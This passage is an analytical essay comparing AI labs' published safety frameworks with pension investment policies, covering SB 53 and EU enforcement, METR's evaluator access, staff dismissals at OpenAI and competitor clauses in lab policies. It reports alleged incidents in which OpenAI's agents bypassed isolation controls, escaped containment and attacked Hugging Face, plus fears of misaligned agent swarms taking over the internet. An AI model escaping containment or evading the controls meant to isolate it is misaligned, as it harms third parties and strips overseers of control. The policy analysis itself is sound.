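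US company pension plans work differently because the people who control the money, called fiduciaries, hold it for someone else. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) doesn't require a plan to have an IPS, but it does require fiduciaries to follow the plan's governing documents as long as those are consistent with the Act. In guidance first issued in 1994, the US Labor Department took the view that an investment policy is one of these documents if it comes from the fiduciary who appoints the investment managers. The managers must then comply with it. A fiduciary whose breach causes a loss must personally repay it, and the plan's members, its other fiduciaries and the Labor Department can sue.

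ERISA lists the duty to follow plan documents separately from the duty to invest prudently, so even a prudent purchase can break a written limit. In *Dardaganis v. Grace Capital* (1989), a federal appeals court held a manager liable for putting more than the permitted 50 percent of a fur industry pension fund into shares.

Vaguer clauses are harder to enforce. In *Tussey v. ABB* (2012), a trial judge treated the IPS of an engineering company's retirement plan as binding. The judge awarded the members $13.4 million over record-keeping costs and $21.8 million over replacing one fund with another. Two years later, an appeals court upheld the first award, set aside the second, and held that judges should generally defer to the fiduciaries' reasonable reading of plan documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has similar latitude, because interpreting the policy is part of the job.

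Public pension funds and university endowments fall outside ERISA. Usually only the state's attorney general can sue over how a university manages its endowment, which may help explain why trustees departed so easily from their payout rules.

Large funds also pay others to look for breaches. A custodian bank records every trade and can automatically compare the holdings with the mandate, often by the next day. This works well for numerical limits, such as a cap of 50 percent. Consultants report on the managers every quarter and use more judgement, but they may have conflicts of interest. When staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, examined 24 pension consultants in 2005, they found that more than half of the firms or their affiliates also did business with investment managers.

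### Unilever against Merrill Lynch

The best-known dispute over a written risk limit took place in England. Unilever's pension fund had about £1 billion with Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch bought in 1997. Mercury's target was to beat a benchmark by 1 percentage point a year, and the agreement set a "downside tolerance" of 3 points below the benchmark over any four quarters. In the 15 months from the start of 1997, Mercury fell more than 10 points behind the benchmark. The fund sued for £130 million, arguing that Mercury had run the portfolio negligently and taken far more risk than the agreement allowed. Merrill Lynch denied negligence and settled during the trial in December 2001, reportedly for about £70 million, without admitting liability.

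A manager can't promise a return, because markets are unpredictable, but can control how far the portfolio differs from the benchmark. The return is then evidence of how much risk the manager took.

| Standard deviation of yearly results against the benchmark | Chance of falling more than 3 points behind in a year | Chance of falling more than 10 points behind in 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.3% | Less than one in a million |
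| 4 points | 16% | 0.6% |
| 6 points | 25% | 5% |

A cautious manager could miss the 3-point tolerance through bad luck about once in 44 years. A shortfall of 10 points is hard to explain without a riskier portfolio, even though real markets produce extreme results more often than a normal distribution predicts. No judge ruled on the argument, but the number in the agreement gave the trustees a basis for making it. A lab that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gives a court a much less definite standard to apply.

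### Laws on published frameworks

Williams and Freund name three laws that build on the companies' voluntary policies: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A code of practice spells out what the EU Act requires of developers of the most capable models. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

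| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a framework | Much the same | Give regulators a framework, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
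| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must cover topics such as capability thresholds, safeguards, model weight security and the use of outside assessors. The law largely lets each company decide what its framework says, but the company must then follow it. The company must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

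California's attorney general can act against a company that breaks or misdescribes its framework, but the law doesn't set how strict the framework must be. A company may therefore lawfully weaken its framework, as long as it still covers the required subjects. The company has 30 days to publish the change, so outsiders may spend a month reading a version that it has already replaced.

The EU rules give developers less freedom to change their frameworks. A developer that has signed the code must send regulators an updated framework within five business days and explain the changes. The new version must still define which risks are acceptable, and the European Commission can challenge it as inadequate under the Act. However, the public may see only a summary.

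The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion.

### Allegations and enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having a High level of cybersecurity ability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against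 the party that drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would read a safety framework the same way, since no court seems to have ruled on a claim under SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the breach of Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The case may still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to pursue violations of other statutes.

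Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the number of escapes suggests that OpenAI's containment system was weak and not just that it had bad luck, much as Mercury's shortfall was evidence about its portfolio.

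These are allegations, and OpenAI has its own account of the summer. In August, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and promised more isolated testing environments and additional monitoring. The two sides also disagree over access to evidence. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

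The lawsuit could cost OpenAI very little or a great deal, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a business misled, and a million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders that would change how the company works.

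US financial regulators have used similar reasoning against investment firms that didn't do what they had told clients. In 2022 Goldman Sachs's asset management arm paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that included failing to follow its own written procedures for researching funds with environmental and social aims. The firm sold these funds by choice, but it had to follow the procedures once it had adopted them. A voluntary safety policy can gain legal force in the same way once a company tells the public that it follows the policy.

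### What a prospectus adds

Anthropic's share sale in November created another group of people who can sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can claim compensation if a prospectus misstated an important fact or left out something they needed to avoid being misled, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell 10 percent below their offering price, the buyers in its $81 billion sale would be down $8.1 billion. A court that found the prospectus misleading could order Anthropic to compensate them for the fall, except for any part the company could show had other causes.

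A warning about a risk can also mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security problems as a possibility when it had allegedly already found one. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to amend its prospectus once the acceleration it had warned about happened, and its potential liability was far greater than under SB 53.

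But securities law protects investors' money, so shareholders would have no loss to claim for if a dangerous model raised profits. Courts are also reluctant to treat general promises of good conduct as statements of fact. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court reasoned that such codes are "inherently aspirational". Anthropic could make a similar argument about its Roadmap goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

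### Outside checks on Anthropic

Anthropic must commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, such as publishing its reports on time. The reviewer does not assess whether the company reached the right conclusions. This review is the policy's closest equivalent to a custodian's check, but it happens far less often. A lapse that begins on a random day will last six months on average before the next annual review.

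One of Anthropic's lapses lasted longer than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. The contractors may have posed little danger, but the classifiers were central to ASL-3. An automatic check could have found the gap within a day. Each morning, for example, Anthropic could test every route into its models with a harmless request that the classifiers should block, and raise an alarm if a model answered.

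The disclosure also shows how much outsiders depend on the company's candour. Commenting on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was grateful for alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to reveal, but had to presume that the company was not leaving out the worst. Williams and Freund describe the system as Anthropic "grading its own homework".

Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model beyond the automated research threshold and is "significantly redacted". Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can decide that the redactions are significant, so the executives can't block a review on their own. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board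 and the LTBT, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's conduct and its redactions, but can't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic's declaration in November should make such a review more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. The requirement applies once Anthropic concludes that a particular model crosses the threshold, and the declaration didn't name a model. Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could argue that no model in that report has crossed the threshold. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway.

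### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, under terms that changed during 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report that included both an original and an updated assessment, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to the criticism. An outside reviewer can therefore have some effect without the power to impose penalties.

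On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

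Three sets of reviews show how the terms worked in practice. The first is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The second is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three METR researchers who worked under an agreement that predated the October announcement. The third is the pair of publications on automated research that METR released on 5 November.

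| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, March | Unredacted report and other materials | METR could comment on the redactions | Five, which METR judged mostly appropriate |
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | None |
| Automated research, 5 November | Private report, scores of unreleased models, internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration |

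Anthropic had the most control over the October review and redacted nothing from it, perhaps because METR had seen little beyond the report itself. In November METR had seen much more, so there was more to redact. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing such information could work against safety. But the same redactions keep outsiders from checking whether Anthropic responded properly to its own threshold.

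METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing. Brinsa notes that during the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

A custodian is in a stronger position than METR because it holds the assets, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic shows it. Few others can repeat METR's work. A second evaluator with the same access would help, and so would a regulator that received the redacted evidence in confidence. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services, so its role raises the same question about conflicts of interest that SEC staff raised about pension consultants.

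Comparisons between companies would help too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. If several companies accept the same terms, a company that refuses a request will have to explain why.

Even complete access wouldn't turn these reviews into audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verification because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the danger of losing control of AI. Cotra would rather companies published the underlying evidence so that more people can work out the standards. The argument is strongest for judgements about overall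 risk. An auditor could already check simpler claims, such as whether the classifiers were running or how much computing power the safety team received.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

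OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that the job was to talk to METR, and that OpenAI objected to how this was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

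Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company is entitled to protect. Nobody outside the company can judge the dismissals without knowing what the three disclosed and what their instructions were. But whichever account is right, other employees will probably say less to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired.

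The law gives employees who talk to outside evaluators only limited protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, but it doesn't specify what they may tell METR. A company could solve much of this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what staff may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

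### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Lawyers who advise US pension plans often recommend a flexibly worded IPS, and some recommend having none, because ERISA doesn't require one and plaintiffs can quote any specific sentence in it. The Unilever case gave investment managers a similar reason to avoid putting a figure on their downside tolerance.

AI companies have the same incentive to promise less, though its strength depends on the penalty. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion is considering a safety commitment that it has a 20 percent chance of breaking. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000, about two minutes of revenue, so the fine alone would give the company little reason to weaken the commitment. Under the EU's maximum fine, the expected fine is $300 million, which would give it a much stronger reason.

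Because Anthropic and OpenAI have separate compliance documents, they can keep ambitious goals in one text while promising regulators only what they are sure they can deliver. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and uses its own definition of catastrophic risk instead of SB 53's. Separating the documents may protect a company less than it hopes, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance document, and California's case against OpenAI includes statements the company made to reassure the public.

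Fear of embarrassment seems to explain Anthropic's largest retreat, dropping its implied commitment to pause, at least as well as fear of a fine does. The change came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which might suggest that the law caused it, but Anthropic gave other reasons and already had a separate document for its legal duties.

Legal force can also make the least committed developers promise more. A developer that would rather publish nothing must now publish a framework in California, and in the EU it must also decide which risks it won't accept. The companies most likely to promise less are those that had promised more than the law requires. Legislators can limit these reductions by setting minimum safeguards themselves, so that a company can't reduce its duties by rewriting its own document.

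They can also be more lenient with companies that report their own failures. Under a Labor Department programme, people who run pension plans can avoid a lawsuit by the department if they correct certain breaches and restore any losses. A similar rule for AI companies might excuse a first breach if the company disclosed it within 30 days and fixed it, but impose the full penalty if investigators found it first. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its classifiers. If the state fined it as heavily as a company that had hidden the same lapse, other labs would have less reason to look for their own.

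## Where the comparison fails: rivals, outsiders and irreversible harm

Before legislators hold AI companies to their safety policies, they should ask whether a rule that suits an investor also suits a lab. The case for copying investors is an argument from analogy, and it rests on five premises:

1. People choose better in calm conditions than under pressure.
2. Someone who keeps to the rule doesn't make other people more dangerous.
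3. Whoever writes the rule suffers most of the harm from breaking it.
4. Experience shows roughly where the limits should lie.
5. There is a way back from a mistake.

The premise about pressure also holds fairly well for decisions such as whether to release a finished model. The other four are roughly true of most investors but false or doubtful for AI companies. Some of these differences favor a stricter rule and others a looser one.

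### Rivals in finance

An investor who buys shares in a crash helps support their price, so the rule slightly protects other investors too. But professional money managers do have rivals. Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the British fund manager Phillips & Drew, kept clients' money out of expensive shares in the late 1990s. Many clients moved to managers who were buying those shares, and Dye left the firm early in 2000, within weeks of the peak in technology stocks.

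Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had to keep dancing while the music played. A bank that stopped lending would have lost business to less careful ones. Regulators later raised capital requirements for all large banks. Finance therefore does address dangerous competition, but through common rules, whereas an investment policy statement binds only one investor.

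### The collective action argument

Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risks low whatever others do, because the danger to society depends on every developer's models. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

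In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow all frontier AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that US labs and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China.

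In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather hold back together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a rival's pause is an opportunity in a prisoner's dilemma too. The AI race differs only if some company prefers racing even to a joint slowdown. Such a company would not join any agreement to slow down, so a government would have to restrain it.

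### Two labs and a pause

Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful lab would create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it were the first to build a very powerful model, or 0.5 percent if it paused beforehand to improve its safeguards. Its only rival would create a 4 percent risk if it were first. If the careful lab doesn't pause, the rival has a 30 percent chance of being first, so the total risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9 percent.

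| | Chance that the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30% | 1.9% |
| Pause that costs little ground | 35% | 1.7% |
| Break-even pause | 40% | 1.9% |
| Pause that costs the lead | 60% | 2.6% |

A pause makes the careful lab's own model safer in every case, but it reduces the total risk only if the rival's chance stays below 40 percent. In general, let *p* be the rival's chance without a pause, *s* and *s*′ the careful lab's risk before and after pausing, and *r* the rival's risk. The pause is worthwhile if it raises the rival's chance by less than

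(1 − *p*)(*s* − *s*′)/(*r* − *s*′).

Here that is 0.7 × 0.5/3.5, or 10 percentage points. If the rival's risk were 20 percent, the lab could give up less than 2 points. If it were 1.5 percent, the lab could give up 35 points.

How much ground a lab loses by pausing depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the careful lab's expected lead is a little over three months, with a standard deviation of six months because nobody knows the true gap. The rival then has a 30 percent chance of being first. Delaying all the lab's work by six weeks raises that chance to 38 percent, by seven weeks to the break-even point of 40 percent, and by nearly five months to 60 percent.

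Delaying only part of the work helps the rival much less. In the example, the two to three days that Lifland estimated for Anthropic's pretraining delay would raise the rival's chance by about half a percentage point. The careful lab's own risk would only have to fall from 1 percent to 0.98 percent to offset that. So fear of losing the lead is a serious objection to long pauses but a weak one to short or partial ones.

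A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about that delay makes a similar calculation with higher stakes. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, the commenter argues, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That is right if stopping means leaving the race. But suppose a temporary pause cut the risk of a bad outcome if Anthropic is first from 20 to 10 percent, and the rival began with a 30 percent chance of being first. The pause would then lower the overall risk as long as it raised the rival's chance by less than about 23 points.

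### An argument that any lab can use

The illustration assumes that the lab considering a pause is the safer one. If the two labs are equally dangerous, any pause that makes one of them safer reduces the total risk, unless the rival is certain to win. So the argument depends on how much safer one lab is than the other, which each lab estimates for itself.

Suppose each lab believes that its own risk is 1 percent and the other's is 4 percent. Each will refuse a pause that would raise the other's chance of being first from 30 to 60 percent, sincerely believing that it is protecting the world from the other lab. But if the true risk is 2.5 percent for both, and pausing would halve the pausing lab's risk, the pause would cut the total risk from 2.5 to 2 percent.

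Amodei's September essay gives a reason to doubt that the difference between labs is large. He warns against dismissing the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. If labs share weaknesses, each has less reason to think it must stay ahead for everyone's sake.

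Anthropic may still be right that it is more careful than others. But a company that uses this argument should publish evidence that it is more careful, not just evidence that a rival is close behind. Anthropic's policy requires some of this. If the company justifies going ahead partly by the dangers that other companies' models already pose, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

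### Whether a pause would move others

The illustration also assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the careful lab does. Williams and Freund think a pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled serious danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

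Karnofsky expects the opposite effect in the political conditions of early 2026. He thinks a lab that paused without compelling evidence would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also compares the situation to a game in which the winning player can most credibly offer a draw. On this view, a lab that has given up its lead has less to bargain with. He accepts that it might be right in future for a lab to pause on its own, and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it.

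In the illustration, if the careful lab's pause led the rival to pause as well, both labs' risks would halve, the rival's chance of being first would stay at 30 percent, and the total risk would be 0.95 percent. If the rival ignored the pause, its chance of being first would rise to 60 percent and the total risk would be 2.6 percent. The careful lab should therefore pause only if the chance that this signal persuades the rival to pause is above about 42 percent. Lifland and Karnofsky could disagree about that chance even if they agreed on every other number.

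There is some evidence that labs influence each other in ways that require less sacrifice. For example, rivals take an interest in practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in his November essay, but he admits to a tension, because a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into both a race towards safer practices and a race towards superintelligence. He doesn't consider this a good trade, particularly since Amodei thinks a company in second place can also set an example.

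None of this shows that a rival would match a long pause. A competitor can easily copy a practice such as letting in outside evaluators, but by pausing too it would give up the advantage it had just gained. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns announced by early September were a good first step. But he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the frontier, and he wanted companies to use the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

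### Lobbying for a common rule

If the problem is collective, the obvious solution is a rule for everyone. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation than it was. The second version of Anthropic's policy had promised that if the company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The current version requires a Risk Report that relies on the marginal risk argument to describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

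Amodei has since answered much of the criticism. In September he proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Lifland supports much of this but thinks Amodei relies too heavily on action within the US. He thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

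Lobbying doesn't fully replace unilateral action, though. Karnofsky has observed that governments can much more easily require practices that companies already follow. If every lab waits for the law before doing anything difficult, legislators will see only the easy practices and may conclude that the others are impractical. A lab that tries a burdensome safeguard for a limited time can therefore strengthen the case for a common rule, even if no rival copies it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is short, but it gives legislators a working example of the longer one that Amodei wants them to require.

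### What the competitor clauses allow

Companies' policies deal with rivals in different ways. The first two versions of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of dangerous rivals, the second more broadly than the first. METR had suggested a similar exception when it first proposed such policies in 2023. It wanted any company using the exception to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that its development was no longer safe.

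The current version has three clauses instead. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it loses that lead or can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, Anthropic must match their protections, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

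These clauses leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic is level with two other labs, one of which is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful, even though this is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, using public evidence about those companies' protections. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions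 to these decisions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes rivals in its general test of acceptable risk. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk of misuse. It may also accept a lower security level than it recommends if others apply that level to similar models. The clause doesn't require a public announcement.

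| Clause | Condition | Effect | Can outsiders check the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | A reckless developer is about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Hardly, because it is a prediction |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A developer is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Partly, once the model is public |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: clear lead | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Must delay if it can't show that the risk is contained | No, because it depends on unreleased models |
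| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful rivals | All relevant competitors can show that the risk is contained | Must match them, with delay if necessary | Only if every competitor cooperates |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: better safeguard | A competitor has a much better and affordable safeguard | Must make a significant effort to match it | Often, if the competitor publishes it |
| OpenAI | A rival has a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, and must announce it | Partly, for released models |
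| Google DeepMind | Public models are similarly capable and poorly protected | May accept a release as adding little risk | Partly, by testing those models |

### Who benefits from ignorance

Outsiders can test how a public model responds to dangerous requests, but they can't see how well a company protects its weights or what it is building internally. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own clauses apply, so the default for those cases matters a great deal.

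When a company can't confirm whether its rivals are careful, OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards, but Anthropic's clause on careful rivals doesn't require it to delay. Suppose rivals are careful half the time, and the company can establish whether they are in one case out of five. OpenAI could then use its exception in at most 10 percent of cases. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals would apply in only 10 percent of cases, although it should apply in 50 percent.

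Karnofsky defends Anthropic's default by arguing that if the company promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, it might have to make a large sacrifice that nobody, inside or outside, thought was wise. He sees the clauses mainly as a signal of intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are small. But the clauses could do more if companies could verify each other's safeguards, so the lack of verification is the more basic problem.

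An evaluator with access to several labs could tell Anthropic whether its rivals met an agreed standard without revealing how they met it. METR has already examined internal models at four companies, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments on pacing verifiable. An evaluator could also answer another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who wondered whether Anthropic had really paused or had reached a natural break between training runs. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises that company's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An evaluator could supply some of that accountability.

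If two labs each wait for proof that the other is careful, neither may move first, even if both would prefer to. They could instead sign the same commitment, to take effect only once an evaluator confirms that both are ready. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting supply.

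### When a rival's danger really is an excuse

Even a perfectly verified clause can rest on bad reasoning about marginal risk. A person planning an attack who already has access to one unguarded model gains little from a second. But each model that might escape control by itself adds another source of danger. If two models each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is almost 4 percent, so the danger from the first doesn't justify the danger from the second.

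Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this distinction. It mentions other public models in its passage on how to judge protections against misuse, but not in the corresponding passage on models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's exception covers all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, but it requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should rule out the worst uses.

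That condition has its own weakness when several companies apply it separately. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 10 percent chance of a serious attack and each additional one adds 1 percentage point. Five more companies could each describe their contribution as small, yet together they would raise the risk to 15 percent. A better clause would require each company to consider what would happen if every company in the same position used the exception.

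Rivalry is therefore a good reason to loosen an unconditional promise to pause for a long time, but not to loosen rules that barely set a company back against its rivals, such as finishing dangerous-capability tests before setting a launch date. It also gives a company no reason to hide that competition influenced its decision, because the governments that might solve the problem won't learn of it from a secret exception.

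### Losses that fall on outsiders

An investor who sells in a panic mostly loses their own money, but a dangerous AI model might harm many people who never bought anything from its developer.

Making companies pay for the harm helps only up to a point, because no company can lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion is considering a safeguard that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. The safeguard prevents an expected $2 billion of harm, which is more than it costs. But even if a court could take everything the company owned, the safeguard would save shareholders only an expected $400 million, so they would reject it.

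A less valuable company has an even weaker incentive. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most companies that might run such agents are worth less than that. Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability for harm, and Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, because the incentives don't line up.

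This difference supports a stricter rule than a company would choose for itself, and it means someone else should help write the rule. Regulators can do this by setting a minimum, as they do for bank capital.

Delay can also harm outsiders. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Axios reported in July that about 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt would hurt many savers. A regulator should count these losses. But a company earns revenue from delivering the benefits and bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it is more likely to underestimate the harm than the benefits.

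### Few thresholds and little feedback

Monthly records of US share returns go back to 1926, which gives about 1,200 observations. An investor can use them to compare rebalancing bands of 1 and 5 percentage points, and will have many opportunities to apply and correct the rule. But US shares have fallen by more than 40 percent only about five times in that period, so investors know far less about crashes than about ordinary months.

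AI companies have even less to learn from. They have declared only a handful of thresholds met, and a record without catastrophes provides little information about a small risk. If each major release had the same risk of catastrophe, ten safe releases would rule out only risks above 26 percent per release, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 safe releases.

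This also makes it hard to know which lab is more careful. Suppose an observer can't tell whether a company's risk is 1 percent or 4 percent per release and thinks the two equally likely. After ten safe releases, the observer should be only 58 percent confident that the lower figure is right. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take 96 safe releases, by which time the models would have changed greatly. The collective action argument depends on a difference in risk between labs, which their safety records can't yet establish.

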